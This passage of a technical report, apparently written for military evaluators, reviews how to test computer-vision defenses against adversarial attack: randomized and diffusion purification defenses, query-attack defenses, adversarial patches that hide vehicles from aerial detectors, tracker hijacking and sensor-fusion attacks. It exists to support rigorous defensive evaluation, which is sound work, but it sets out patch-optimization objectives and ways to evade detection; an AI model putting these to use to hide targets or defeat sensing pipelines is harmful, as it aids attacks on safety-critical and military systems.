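Randomness interferes with several of the usual checks for gradient masking. Testers cannot tell from a plot of the loss whether it is smooth, because the noise makes any plot jagged. Black-box attacks, which often expose masked gradients, also work less well when the same image gets different scores each time. Lucas and colleagues add that testers often have to design a special attack for each kind of randomness.

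They therefore want designers to supply a second version with fixed random numbers. Testers can run a grid search on this version, trying evenly spaced changes to the image along one to six chosen directions, and then run PGD in the same directions. PGD should find nearly every image the grid shows to be vulnerable. On an undefended classifier, a single PGD run found 92 percent of the images on which any of the searches had fooled the classifier, and the grid found 98 percent. On k-Winners-Take-All, which hides its gradient without using randomness, PGD found only 63 percent and the grid found 95 percent.

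Fixing the defense's random noise helps testers find out why an attack fails, but the army will field the random version and needs a score for that too. Fixing the noise can also invalidate a mathematical guarantee, such as the one for randomized smoothing, which depends on fresh noise.

### Diffusion-based purification

Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, introduced DiffPure, a defense that cleans each image with a diffusion model before classifying it. DiffPure first adds noise:

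noisy image = √α · image + √(1 − α) · noise

With α = 0.81, for example, the defense multiplies the image by 0.9 and adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.44. An enemy's change of 0.031 shrinks to 0.028, about a sixteenth of the noise. The diffusion model then removes the noise in many small steps and produces a likely picture, ideally without the enemy's change. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) explains that too little noise leaves the enemy's change in place and too much erases what the image shows.

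Nie and colleagues reported robust accuracy under AutoAttack up to 5.4 points higher than adversarial training on CIFAR-10 and up to 7.7 points higher on ImageNet. The advantage reached 36 points against kinds of attack that the adversarially trained models had not been trained on. The classifier also needs no retraining, which would be useful to an army that already has one.

These claims depend on the gradient the attack used. An ordinary gradient computation stores the result of every denoising step, so its memory use grows with the number of steps. Nie and colleagues instead used the adjoint method, which computes the gradient by solving a second equation backward through the process and uses a constant amount of memory. They noted that the result closely matches the true gradient if the numerical error is small. According to the *Auto-ART* synthesis, later researchers found that testers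 had been computing incorrect gradients through diffusion defenses. *DiffAttack* (2023) attributes the failure of earlier attacks to vanishing or exploding gradients, memory use and randomness, and reports a successful attack designed to overcome those problems.

Lucas and colleagues' experiment gives some idea of how much the randomness contributed. They attacked DiffPure on CIFAR-10 with AutoAttack's version of PGD. DiffPure kept 88 percent accuracy with fresh noise for every run, 83 percent when it alternated between two fixed noise patterns, and 67 percent with a single fixed pattern. They conclude that most of the robustness comes from the denoising.

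The jump from 67 to 83 percent suggests that the attack handled the alternation badly. An attacker who knows both patterns can compute a gradient for each and average the two exactly. Fooling the model under both patterns may be somewhat harder than under one, but that seems unlikely to explain a gain of 16 points. If so, the 88 percent is probably too high. The 67 percent may also be too high, because Lucas and colleagues used DiffPure's published code and would have inherited any error in its gradients.

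An army should therefore not accept a diffusion defense based on its AutoAttack score. Its testers should check the gradient on a short version of the denoising process, where they can store every step and compare the results.

### Ensembles and moving targets

An ensemble combines several models, usually by averaging their scores or taking a vote. If it averages scores, an attacker can compute the gradient through all the models. If it instead picks one model at random for each image, the attacker can average the gradients of all the models. With three models, this is EOT with no sampling error, and it takes three times as much computation as attacking one model.

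An ensemble adds robustness only to the extent that inputs altered to fool one model fail to fool the others. Gao and colleagues suggest giving each model independent information, for example from a different kind of sensor, so that the attacker has to solve several separate problems. They call this promising but say nobody yet knows how to design such defenses systematically. Combining many views of the same image looks less promising. Ensemble Everything Everywhere, a defense from 2024, combined predictions from several layers of one network, using copies of each image at several resolutions. Its designers claimed high robust accuracy, but other researchers broke it with an adaptive attack.

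A moving-target defense changes the model over time. Suppose the army rotates the drone among five classifiers, one each week. An enemy who has recovered all five can attack them together, as he would an ensemble. A paint scheme that fools only one of them still works one week in five, which may be enough for an enemy who can choose when to move his tanks.

Rotation is more useful if the army keeps adding models that the enemy hasn't seen. Gao and colleagues point out that outsiders can infer a defense's random transformations from its answers and average over them on their own computers, unless the set of transformations itself changes. But adversarial examples often transfer between models, so an old attack may still work on a new model. Testers can measure transfer by building an attack on four of the classifiers and scoring it on the fifth. They should repeat the test with each classifier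 held out in turn, since some may resemble each other more than others.

### Defenses against query attacks

Other defenses change the model's reported scores so that a black-box attacker cannot tell whether he is making progress. One of them, Adversarial Attack on Attackers (AAA), makes the reported confidence rise over some ranges where the model's actual confidence is falling.

Fu, Guo and Luo (2026), in *Dashed Line Defense*, beat AAA with a simple change to the Square attack. Whenever the attack stalled, it reversed direction and began keeping changes that seemed to set it back. They then built a defense meant to stop this. It divides the range of confidence into narrow bands and alternates between showing the true trend and showing the opposite one, so neither direction is reliable for long. They tested both defenses on ImageNet, with changes limited to 0.05 per pixel and 2,500 queries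 per image. The table shows accuracy on one network under three of their four attacks.

| Attack | No defense | AAA (sine version) | Dashed Line Defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Square | 3.1% | 61.7% | 76.4% |
| Reversing | 6.9% | 41.5% | 77.7% |
| Simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse image | 61.5% | 62.6% | 66.3% |

Fu and colleagues treat 66.3 percent accuracy as their defense's worst case. But simulated annealing left even the undefended network with 61.5 percent accuracy, while the standard attack cut it to 3.1 percent. If an attack fails against an undefended model, its failure against a defended one is weak evidence that the defense works. The test shows that the new defense resists the particular reversal that beat AAA, but not how it would perform against a good attack designed for it.

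Fu and colleagues state that their defense does not cover attacks that use only the model's labels, because it never changes a label. The defense by Javeri and colleagues does not cover these attacks either.

Fu and colleagues also found a random version of their defense easier to bypass than the fixed one. This fits the pattern seen with repeated attempts, since an attacker can submit the same image several times and learn from the different answers.

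### Secret keys and secret designs

Under Kerckhoffs's principle, a vendor may rely on a secret key that the army can replace, but not on a secret design.

*Blind Pre-Processing* (2018) relies mostly on a secret design. It uses obfuscated logic to hide the function that prepares each image, and it describes approximating that function as nearly impossible. The user can also set different keys for different functions. But if an enemy recovers the function from a crashed drone, changing the key may not restore the protection.

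*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) proposes a defense that encrypts each file with AES before the detector examines it. AES is a public standard, so only the key has to stay secret. The method encrypts each 16-byte block separately, so identical blocks stay identical and the detector still has patterns to learn. A new key would change those patterns, so the vendor would presumably have to retrain the detector with each key change. If every drone stores the same key, it stops being secret when the enemy captures one drone. AES's strength in protecting messages also doesn't show that a classifier trained on encrypted data is hard to fool.

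Testers should receive the full design and attack the system twice, once without the current key and once with it. The difference between the scores shows how much protection the army would lose if an enemy captured a drone. Testers should also check how the system generates its random numbers. If every drone starts from the same seed, an enemy who has one can predict what the others will do.

### What the test has to fix

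A robust accuracy score for a randomized defense means little unless the test plan fixes the conditions under which it is measured. The plan should set the number of random draws per attack step and raise it until accuracy stops falling. It should also give plain PGD the same total computing time, since plain PGD is sometimes the better attack.

Testers should record the seeds so that others can repeat the run, but they need new seeds for the final score. Otherwise they may count an image as a successful attack when it fools the model only with the random numbers used to build it.

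Testers should base the number of attempts and the rule for success on how the army will use the system. If one wrong label is enough, they should run each attacked image many times and report how often it fools the model. An image that never fools the model in 100 runs could still have a true success rate of about 3 percent, which would give an enemy with 22 independent attempts an almost 50 percent chance of succeeding at least once. If the system votes over several frames, testers should attack the voted result and use real video to check whether errors in neighboring frames are independent.

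## How are defenses against adversarial patches tested?

An adversarial patch is a printed pattern optimized to make a model miss or mislabel an object. An enemy who can't edit a drone's images can still fasten a patch to a tank. The attacker can change pixels inside the patch by any amount but can't change any outside it, so limiting each pixel's change to 8 brightness levels makes no sense. The threat model has to specify the size, number and position of the patches instead.

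### How a patch fools a detector

Before the drone's classifier can label a vehicle, other software has to find it in the video frame. An object detector finds and labels objects together. A one-stage detector such as YOLOv3 computes many candidate boxes in a single pass. Each box gets a score for every label and an objectness score, which is the detector's confidence that the box contains an object. The detector then drops boxes that score below a threshold. A two-stage detector first proposes regions and then classifies them.

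To hide a tank, a patch has to push the score of every box around it below the detection threshold. To make the detector mislabel the tank, it has to raise the score for another class, such as "bus," above the score for "tank." A patch can also make the detector report a vehicle where there is none.

Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, optimized patches to hide cars from above. In slightly simplified form, their attacker solves this problem:

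minimize E_t[ s(x, p, t) ] + δ · NPS(p) + γ · TV(p) over patches p

Here s is the highest objectness score in image x with the patch in place, and t is a random draw of scale, rotation, brightness and contrast. This is EOT applied to random viewing conditions instead of a defense's random numbers. NPS penalizes colors that a printer can't reproduce, and TV penalizes abrupt changes between neighboring pixels. For strips placed around the car, objectness fell by 33 percent without the TV penalty, 81 percent with a moderate one and 47 percent with a very strong one.

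Without the average over t, the patch might work only in the frame it was made for. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (Shrestha, Mahima and Perera, 2026) measured the difference on SegFormer-B0, a model that outlines vehicles. A printable decal fitted to a single frame removed 26 percent of the vehicle's pixels outside the decal from the model's outline, while one that had to work on every vehicle, altitude and placement removed 3 percent.

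Altitude also removes detail. At 5.6 centimeters per image pixel, a 2-meter decal is about 36 pixels wide, and the camera averages out any detail smaller than a pixel. In Shrestha and colleagues' simulation, the decal succeeded 69 percent of the time from 19 to 30 meters up and 4 percent from 50 to 63 meters. It never succeeded when viewed more than 60 degrees from vertical.

### What an adaptive attacker adds

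Suppose the detector reports a vehicle when the score is above 0.5. Patch A lowers a tank's score from 0.9 to 0.1, but a defense finds the patch and paints it black, which brings the score back to 0.8. Patch B lowers the score only to 0.4, but the defense fails to find it. A fixed attack ignores the defense and picks A because it lowers the score more, so the tank is still detected. An adaptive attack takes the defense into account and hides the tank with B. The extra term in the adaptive attacker's objective depends on how the defense works.

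**Finding and masking.** SAC uses a network trained to outline patches. Jedi looks for regions with unusually high entropy, meaning dense and unpredictable detail, and LGS smooths areas where brightness changes sharply. The attacker adds a penalty for being found:

minimize E_t[ s ] + λ · (share of the patch that the defense masks)

Against LGS, the penalty can simply be the patch's roughness.

**Restoring the image.** Ma, Aldeen and colleagues (2025), in *DisPatch*, regenerate the whole image with a diffusion model, compare the result with the original, and replace the pixels that changed most. NutNet uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses and rebuilds its input, to find blocks that don't look like ordinary images. With r(x) as the rebuilt image, the attacker looks for a patch that survives rebuilding:

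minimize E_t[ s ] + λ · ‖r(x) − x‖², measured over the patch

If r is random, the attacker also averages over its noise. *DiffPAD* (2024), another diffusion defense, presents the randomness added by more diffusion steps as helpful against adaptive attacks, but a test can't show that unless the attacker averages over this randomness.

*PBCAT* (2025) applies adversarial training to detectors. To attack this defense, the attacker optimizes a new patch on the retrained detector and needs no extra term in the loss. Ad-YOLO's training also teaches the detector to recognize "patch" as a label, so the attacker adds λ times the "patch" score to the loss.

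**Certified masking.** ObjectSeeker divides the image along many horizontal and vertical lines and runs the detector on the parts. An attacker has to lower the vehicle's score in all of them:

minimize E_t[ sum of s over all parts ]

If one part of the image shows enough of the vehicle and none of the patch, no patch pattern can lower the detection score for that part. ObjectSeeker's guarantee therefore covers adaptive attacks, but only within a strict threat model. When Ma and colleagues put patches on every person in an image, ObjectSeeker did worse than no defense.

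### The 2025 comparison

Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, compared 11 defenses, 9 without guarantees and 2 certified. They used 13 attacks on 11 detectors to make 94 kinds of patch, then applied these to two standard photograph collections, INRIA-Person and MS COCO, producing 94,000 images. The main task was to find pedestrians, so the scores may not apply to detecting vehicles from the air.

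Zheng and colleagues measured average precision (AP), which rises when a detector finds people and falls when it makes false detections. The attacker had full access to the detector. The baseline test used fixed attacks, and mean AP without a defense was 30.7 percent. The last column below summarizes their conclusions from a separate adaptive test, whose results they plot in a chart.

| Defense | Mean AP, baseline | Lowest AP, baseline | Seconds per image | Under adaptive attack |
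|---|---|---|---|---|
| NutNet | 76.5% | 55.8% | 0.07 | More affected than DIFFender |
| PAD | 76.1% | 41.0% | 32 | Largely unaffected |
| NAPGuard | 75.9% | 46.9% | 0.46 | Affected |
| LGS | 71.6% | 29.6% | 0.83 | Easily bypassed |
| Ad-YOLO | 63.1% | 26.6% | 0.06 | Affected |
| SAC | 60.9% | 20.6% | 0.04 | Easily bypassed |
| Jedi | 58.9% | 19.0% | 3.4 | Relatively robust |
| Zmask | 56.7% | 6.4% | 0.42 | Relatively robust |
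| DIFFender | 56.2% | 12.0% | 12 | Less affected than NutNet |

Rankings against fixed patches don't reliably predict rankings against adaptive ones. NutNet came first against fixed patches, while DIFFender came last on average but lost less performance under adaptive attack. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to the randomness of DIFFender's diffusion model, which makes an adaptive patch harder to train. But the difficulty may only mean that the attack averaged over too few random draws. Their explanation for Jedi and Zmask is more reassuring. Jedi detects high entropy and Zmask detects overactive neurons, and a patch that suppresses either signal also loses much of its effect on the detector.

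A separate test, with one to three patches per image, included the certified defenses. With one patch and YOLOv3, ObjectSeeker scored 69 percent AP, against 87 percent for both PAD and NutNet. But the test used a fixed attack, and defenses without a guarantee, such as PAD and NutNet, look best against fixed attacks.

A defense can also fail on patches unlike those it was trained on. SAC scored 4 percent average precision against one design, a printed "invisibility cloak," and 71 percent after Zheng and colleagues retrained it on their own images, which did not include that design. In *IAP* (2025), nearly invisible patches computed using an image classifier got past SAC every time, while the best of the other patch attacks did so 11.6 percent of the time.

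Buyers should score a defense on how well the detector finds objects, because the defense that locates patches most accurately may not protect the detector best. NAPGuard located patches most accurately, but attacks succeeded least often against NutNet.

### Is PAD robust, or does it mask its gradient?

Jing, Wang and colleagues (2024) expect any patch to be largely unrelated to its surroundings and to differ from them in image quality, and their defense, *PAD*, uses both properties to find patches. PAD slides a window across the image and measures how much each position reveals about its neighbors. It also recompresses the image as a JPEG and records how much each pixel changes. It combines the two sets of measurements into one map, sets the lowest 80 percent of the values to zero and removes stray specks. The Segment Anything Model (SAM), a general-purpose network, then outlines every region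 in the image, and PAD paints a region black if more than half of it overlaps with what remains of the map.

Zheng and colleagues attribute PAD's resistance to SAM's complexity and PAD's reliance on differences in meaning, which they say make it difficult to optimize gradients for an adaptive attack. Gradient masking would cause the same difficulty, so patches that beat PAD may still exist. Several steps in PAD block gradients, including the rounding in JPEG compression, the cutoff at 80 percent and the yes-or-no choice of regions. SAM is a neural network and would normally have a usable gradient, so these other steps may be the bigger obstacle.

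Shrestha and colleagues ran into a similar problem when attacking an undefended network, UPerNet-Swin-T. Their attack succeeded 0.5 percent of the time, hardly better than an unoptimized decal. The attack's loss had risen during optimization when it should have fallen, so the low success rate didn't show that the network's design made it immune. After they changed the loss function and the way they represented the decal's colors, the attack succeeded 5.9 percent of the time.

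BPDA would be the natural next test of PAD. A network trained to predict which pixels PAD will black out would be a better substitute than a function that returns its input unchanged. That function isn't enough because its gradient gives the attacker no information about how to avoid being masked. *Keep It Real* (2025) used a similar method against defenses that clean images by compressing them. It trained a network to imitate the compression and used that network's gradient, which produced one of its two best attacks.

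At 32 seconds per image, running PAD for 1,000 attack steps on a single image would take about 9 hours, and a patch has to work on many images. Testers could instead train the imitation on stored PAD outputs, use it for most of the search, and run the real PAD only occasionally and for the final score. If AP fell sharply, PAD had been masking its gradient. If it didn't, testers would still have to check that the imitation predicted PAD's masks correctly for the new patches before becoming more confident in PAD.

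Nobody seems to have published this attack. Zheng and colleagues don't explain in their main text how they attacked PAD, and Jing and colleagues report no adaptive attack in theirs, so PAD's robustness is unproven.

There is already evidence that PAD fails in other conditions. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) tested PAD on high-resolution driving images, using patches designed to fool the detector alone. PAD often missed the patches or found only a small part of them. On one set of images, switching PAD on raised the attack's success rate from 38 to 51 percent, and on another it lowered the rate only from 60 to 57 percent. The paper attributes these failures to the small size of the objects, and vehicles seen from a drone are also small.

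In tests with printed patches, Zheng and colleagues found that PAD tends to mistake people for patches and black them out. An attacker might therefore not need to evade PAD, and could instead try optimizing a pattern to make it black out the whole tank.

### Printed patches

Zheng and colleagues photographed 30 kinds of printed patch with a phone. Average precision rose from 60 to 85 percent as the distance grew to 9 meters, because the patches lost their effect. Defenses that did well on digital images generally did well on these photographs too, except for PAD, which ranked below several defenses it had beaten on digital images.

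Ma and colleagues attached a 12-inch printed patch to a person and filmed indoors, in outdoor light and in shadow. They counted the person as hidden if YOLOv3's confidence was no higher than 0.9, a strict standard for detection that makes attacks look more successful. The patch hid the person in 80 to 100 percent of frames with no defense, 21 to 40 percent with PAD, 23 to 27 percent with NutNet and 17 to 26 percent with DisPatch. All results are for a fixed patch.

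Aerial tests have covered attacks without defenses. Woo and Lee compare a patch on a car's roof with strips laid on the ground around it. In digital tests, the strips worked better, cutting objectness by 86 percent, compared with 73 percent for the roof patch. In printed tests from about 40 meters up, the roof patch worked better, leaving 20 to 34 percent of the original objectness, while the strips left 43 to 75 percent. Woo and Lee suggest that small placement errors and changes of viewpoint make the strips less effective, whereas a roof patch moves with the car. The caption of their printed results cites a 2022 paper by Du and colleagues, so these measurements may not be new.

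Woo and Lee's digital results also show why a test needs an unoptimized pattern as a control. A random pattern on the roof cut the detector's average precision from 56 to 20 percent, and the optimized patch cut it to 6. The random pattern thus produced nearly three quarters of the drop, although Woo and Lee credit mainly the optimized pattern. In Shrestha and colleagues' simulation, no optimized decal beat an ordinary one of the same size by more than 2.6 percentage points on any of four detectors. Without this control, a test may credit a defense with removing an effect that the attack's optimization did not cause.

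Shrestha and colleagues also printed their decal, put it on two die-cast model vehicles and photographed them from distances equivalent to flying altitude. The decal never hid a vehicle in the 21 pairs of photographs within the simulated range. That puts its true success rate below 13.3 percent with 95 percent confidence, which does not rule out the simulated rate of 12.1 percent. A decal with the simulated rate would still fail in all 21 attempts about 7 percent of the time if the attempts were independent. The photographs came from only seven poses, which makes the evidence weaker still. Shrestha and colleagues cite earlier work by Hartnett and colleagues, who printed patches for overhead detectors and found the attack much harder than previous studies had suggested.

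Neither aerial paper tested military vehicles, so an army can't read off from them how well a defended detector would find a camouflaged tank.

### What a range test can add

On a test range, the army can use full-size vehicles, its own camera and real flight paths. The tests then include dust, glare, motion and oblique views, which simulations and toy vehicles reproduce poorly. They also show how often the defense blacks out ordinary markings, nets or cargo, and how well the detector performs without tracking or a second sensor.

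A test range is a poor place to search for an attack because each attempt requires printing a patch and flying over it. Testers should search digitally against the complete defended model, then print several of the best patches for the range. These should include some that did slightly worse digitally, because the ranking can change outdoors. Woo and Lee's strips, for example, would have outperformed the alternatives in a digital test but done worse than them outdoors.

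Testers should film each vehicle bare, with a plain patch of the same size, and with the adversarial patch. If the defense works on recorded images, they can run the same footage with the defense on and off. If a patch fails even with the defense off, its failure isn't evidence that the defense works. Testers should check the model's results on the bare vehicles before filming the rest. Shrestha and colleagues couldn't score their outlining model on printed decals because it had outlined the unaltered vehicle well enough in only 5 of 24 photographs.

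A test in which no patch succeeds is stronger evidence the more passes it includes. To show with 95 percent confidence that a particular patch succeeds less than 5 percent of the time, the army needs 59 independent passes without a success. That result would still apply only to the patches the army printed.

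## What changes when the target is a whole sensor-to-decision pipeline?

A patch that hides a tank from the detector in one video frame may make no difference to the crew, because later software combines data from many frames and sometimes several sensors. But an attacker can also exploit that software.

Suppose the drone's camera films a tank. Image-processing software shrinks each frame to the size the detector needs. The detector draws a box around the tank, and a tracker links that box to boxes from earlier frames. Fusion software then compares the result with data from another sensor, such as a lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. A decision aid ranks the tank among possible targets, and an operator decides what to do.

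| Stage | What helps the attacker | What hinders the attacker | Does the gradient pass through? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor | The enemy controls how the object looks | Distance, light and blur remove fine detail | No, but a simulated camera can supply one |
| Image processing | Some scaling routines use only a few pixels | Filters may remove the change | Sometimes; rounding blocks it |
| Detector | Networks have known weaknesses | A patch must work from many views | Usually |
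| Tracker | A false motion can outlast the attack | Brief misses have no effect | Not through matching or frame counts |
| Fusion | One altered sensor can spoil a joint result | Another sensor may still detect the object | Through a network, but not through fixed rules |
| Decision aid | One error can change what the sensor sees next | Rules can overrule the network | Not through fixed rules |
| Operator | People may not check what the system doesn't flag | People can look at the video again | No |

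### Attacks through image scaling

Suppose the software shrinks a picture by keeping every fourth pixel in each direction, or one pixel in 16. An attacker who changes only those pixels controls the whole small picture, while the large one looks almost unchanged to a person. *Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (2017) is an early description of this attack. *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (2023) points out that it would work even on a network that resisted every adversarial example, because the network correctly labels the picture it receives. A tester who feeds the classifier pictures that are already small would miss the weakness.

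Area scaling, which averages over all the pixels, is a simple way to prevent the attack. *Downscaling Attack and Defense* (2020) concludes that such attacks are easy to detect and defeat, and that only some common scaling methods are vulnerable by default. An enemy who paints a tank also can't control individual camera pixels, so the attack mainly threatens images that reach the software as files. Testers should still check which scaling routine the vendor uses.

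### Attacks on the tracker

Suppose a patch hides the tank in 80 percent of frames and the tracker drops a target after ten missed frames in a row. If the misses were independent, the chance of missing any ten consecutive frames would be 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 percent. But neighboring frames show the patch from nearly the same angle and distance, so misses tend to cluster. If the patch hid the tank throughout 80 percent of the drone's passes and never in the others, the chance would be 80 percent.

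The result also depends on the length of the pass and the tracker's settings. Even if misses were independent, a run of ten would first occur after about 42 frames on average, or 1.4 seconds of video at 30 frames per second. If the tracker required 60 misses in a row, the average time would be about 30 hours. Testers therefore need to record the order of hits and misses as well as the success rate.

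Jia, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough*, studied a tracker with the 60-frame limit. They concluded that an attack that only erases detections must succeed on more than 98 percent of frames, based on dividing 59 by 60. This threshold is a poor one. If misses were independent across frames, a 98.3 percent success rate would hide the object for 60 given frames only about 36 percent of the time. A patch could also succeed with a much lower average if it worked for 60 frames in a row and then stopped working.

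Their own attack, tracker hijacking, needs far fewer frames. A typical tracker estimates each object's position and speed, predicts where the object will appear next, and looks for a box that overlaps the prediction. Suppose a stationary vehicle has a box 60 pixels wide. In one frame, the attacker replaces it with a box 20 pixels to the right. The boxes overlap, so the tracker accepts the new one and, if it gives the detector's output full weight, infers a speed of 20 pixels per frame. The attacker then hides the vehicle for two more frames. When the real box returns, the predicted box is 80 pixels away, so the tracker can't match the two.

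Jia and colleagues tested this on 20 driving clips they selected from a random sample of 100. Attacking three frames in a row succeeded almost every time, while an attack that only erased the box succeeded at most 25 percent of the time. An attack counted as successful if the vehicle no longer matched an existing track, which doesn't necessarily cause a crash. The three-frame attack was digital and computed new patch contents for each frame, whereas a printed patch can't change between frames.

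After a hijacking, the false track can last for 60 frames, while the tracker must detect the real vehicle six times in a row before giving it a new track. A longer track memory therefore protects against brief misses but prolongs the effect of a hijacking.

Memory can also make hiding an object much harder than faking one. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tried published sign-hiding attacks on four commercial car models without access to their software. Of 30 combinations of car, sign and attack, 28 had no effect, and the overall success rate was 6.67 percent, compared with an average of 51.6 percent in the original papers. One likely reason is that the cars remember a detected sign until they have passed it. To hide a sign, an attack has to succeed every time the car could detect it, but a fake sign has to fool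 the car only once. With ten independent chances and a 50 percent success rate at each, hiding works 0.1 percent of the time and faking 99.9 percent. Tanks would similarly be harder to hide from a drone that keeps every detected vehicle on its map, and decoys would be easier to use against it.

### Why a component score can mislead

In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) printed stop signs altered by published attacks, filmed them from 4 to 45 meters away, and measured how often each detector missed them. They then simulated a car with a tracker, planner and controller, and randomly dropped its detections at the measured rates. The strongest attack succeeded 71.2 percent of the time against the detector YOLOv2, but none of the attacks made the car run a stop sign at 25, 30 or 35 miles per hour.

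Most of the misses occurred far from the sign, before the car had to brake. Many would also have happened without an attack. YOLOv2 never detected even an unaltered sign from more than 20 meters away. Its published miss rates for the unaltered sign average 66 percent over the same distances, so the attack added only about 5 percentage points.

Wang and colleagues then redesigned the attacks for distances between where the detector can first find the sign and where the car must start braking. They also matched the sign sizes used in the optimization to what a moving camera records. An object's apparent size s is inversely proportional to its distance, so at constant speed the number of frames at each size is proportional to 1/s². A sign therefore appears 40 pixels wide in four times as many frames as it appears 80 pixels wide.

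Against YOLOv5, the redesign raised the average success rate over all distances from 41.0 to 62.3 percent. At 35 miles per hour, the share of runs in which the car ran the stop sign rose from zero to 100 percent. Across the attacks and speeds compared, that share rose by about 70 percentage points on average.

The zero for the original attacks may not hold in the field. With gentler braking and a tracker that dropped the sign after five missed frames, one of them made the car run the sign in half of the trials. The simulation also dropped each detection independently within a distance band, so it left out the streaks of misses that a real patch may cause. An army should test the tracker with the settings it will use in the field, and replay real sequences of detections instead of relying on average rates.

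A component score can also understate the danger. In *FlyTrap*, Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025) attacked person-following drones, which try to keep the tracker's box around the person the same size in the picture. They printed a pattern on an umbrella that made the tracker draw a smaller box. The control software responded as if the person were moving away and flew the drone closer.

On recorded video, the pattern used by Xie and colleagues scored an average of 53.6 percent across four trackers and a range of success thresholds. In flights with white-box access, it pulled the drone close enough for capture, a sensor attack or a crash every time. The recorded score was low partly because it included very strict thresholds. The drone's distance could halve even when the tracker's box shrank by much less than those thresholds required. Xie and colleagues also captured or crashed commercial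 drones without access to the drones' models.

### Does a second sensor help?

Some fusion software applies a fixed rule to the finished detections from two sensors. If it reports a vehicle when either sensor detects one, an enemy has to hide the vehicle from both. If it requires both sensors to agree, hiding the vehicle from one is enough. A decoy has to fool only one sensor under the first rule, but both under the second.

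Other fusion software feeds both sensors' data into one network, where a change to one input can spoil the combined result. *Fusion is Not Enough* (Cheng, Choi and colleagues, 2023) attacked six camera-lidar models using only patches aimed at the camera. Averaged across these six and a camera-only model, the detection score of the targeted object fell from 0.728 to 0.156. In two of the models, patches on the road or a wall also hid other objects nearby. Attacking only the lidar can work too. According to the survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), Hallyburton and colleagues used false laser signals to defeat all eight lidar and fusion algorithms they tested.

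Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, attacked a camera and lidar at once by changing an object's shape. Their altered objects, such as a traffic cone that looked worn or broken, escaped detection more than 91 percent of the time on recorded driving scenes. A 3D-printed object evaded a real lidar in 107 of 108 frames. In a simulator, a car hit the altered cone in all 100 runs and never hit a normal one. A second sensor adds protection only if the enemy can't fool both with the same object and the fusion software uses the sensor that still works.

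### When rules overrule the network

*Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (Wong, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested patches on three complete driving programs in a simulator. Patches meant to stop the car worked on all three. Patches meant to steer it off course fooled the networks of two programs, TCP and NEAT, but the cars stayed in their lanes. Both programs follow GPS directions when the network's planned path deviates too far from them. With these rules switched off, the patch pushed TCP's car out of its lane. NEAT's car still followed the road, probably because of the controller that turns its planned path into steering commands.

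The attacker in this experiment knew the networks' weights but not the rules, so the patches were not adapted to the complete programs. Wong and colleagues also replaced the planned direction with a constant left turn, and the rules still kept the cars in their lanes. Such rules catch large deviations like this one, but an attacker who knew the limit might stay just below it. Wong and colleagues leave attacks that use this knowledge to future work.

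### Building an adaptive attack on a pipeline

Testers should first define what counts as a successful attack on the mission, such as keeping the tank off the operator's screen for 30 seconds. They can then insert false outputs by hand, as Wong and colleagues did, to find the weakest stage. For example, they might delete the tank's bounding box for 20 frames, shift it sideways, or remove the lidar data, and see which change makes the mission fail. This shows what the attack has to achieve before anyone optimizes a patch.

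Where possible, the testers then build a differentiable version of the pipeline. Cao and colleagues simulated the camera and lidar with software that provides gradients from the sensor data back to the object's shape. The lidar software divided space into cells and counted the points in each, which blocks the gradient because a point is either inside a cell or outside it. They replaced this yes-or-no test with a smooth function. The simplest one counted a point inside a cell as 0.504 instead of 1, so they switched to a steeper function that gave almost exactly 1. They got around the fixed fusion rules by lowering the object's score in both the camera and lidar networks, because an object that neither network detects can't appear in the fused result.

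An attacker may also have to get past a defense that checks for consistency over time. Xie and colleagues tested PercepGuard, which raises an alarm when a bounding box's movement over several frames doesn't fit its label. It caught their original umbrella pattern 60.7 percent of the time, but only 2.8 percent of the time after they required the false boxes to move like a pedestrian's.

For stages without a useful gradient, testers can run a black-box search in a simulator, scoring the whole mission after each change to the attack. If each simulated mission takes a minute, 10,000 attempts take about a week on one computer, so it makes sense to use gradients for the patch's thousands of pixels and the simulator for a few choices, such as the patch's position and when the tank moves. *MetAdv* (2025) describes a platform for testing driving systems this way, with software alone, real hardware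 or a real vehicle in the loop. The final score should still come from the vendor's actual pipeline.

### What carries over from cars

Apart from the scaling attacks and the umbrella experiments, these results come from cars, driving footage or driving simulators. A car approaches a stop sign along a predictable path and has to brake by a certain point, so an attacker knows which frames matter. A drone may circle a tank for minutes and get many more chances to detect it. Military systems may also use infrared cameras or radar, which printed colors may hardly affect. The umbrella experiments are closer to military use, but they involved small drones following one person, mainly from within 20 meters.

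The success rates are therefore a poor guide to how often a military system would fail. The ways the pipelines failed are more likely to carry over, because military tracking and fusion software also has to determine when to drop a target and how to resolve disagreements between sensors.

### Which test does the army need?

A component test is enough to reject a component that fails its own contract requirement. It may also be enough to accept a system that gives the operator one label per picture, if no later software changes the label and the test includes image processing. The army needs an end-to-end test when the system uses earlier frames, combines sensors or moves in response to its own output. It also needs one if the vendor argues that the tracker makes up for a weak detector, and the attack in that test has to target both together.

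The end-to-end test should include the operator if the army counts on people to catch errors. Xie and colleagues chose to pull the drone closer partly because an operator can reselect a lost target. Wong and colleagues assumed no human was involved. Cao's and Xie's teams ran user studies of how conspicuous their objects were, but those studies don't measure whether a crew would correct the system's mistakes.

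To measure that, the army could ask trained crews to work through recorded missions without telling them which ones include an attack. The crews should have the same screens, workload and time limits as in the field. A crew may spot a tank the detector missed if it sees the full video, but not if it sees only the system's alerts. Testers should record whether the crew finds the tank, how long it takes, and how often the crew accepts a false label. When the system's output steers the drone, they should repeat the test in a live simulator, since recorded video can't show what the camera would have seen after a different decision.

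## Do language-model guardrails hold up under adaptive attack?

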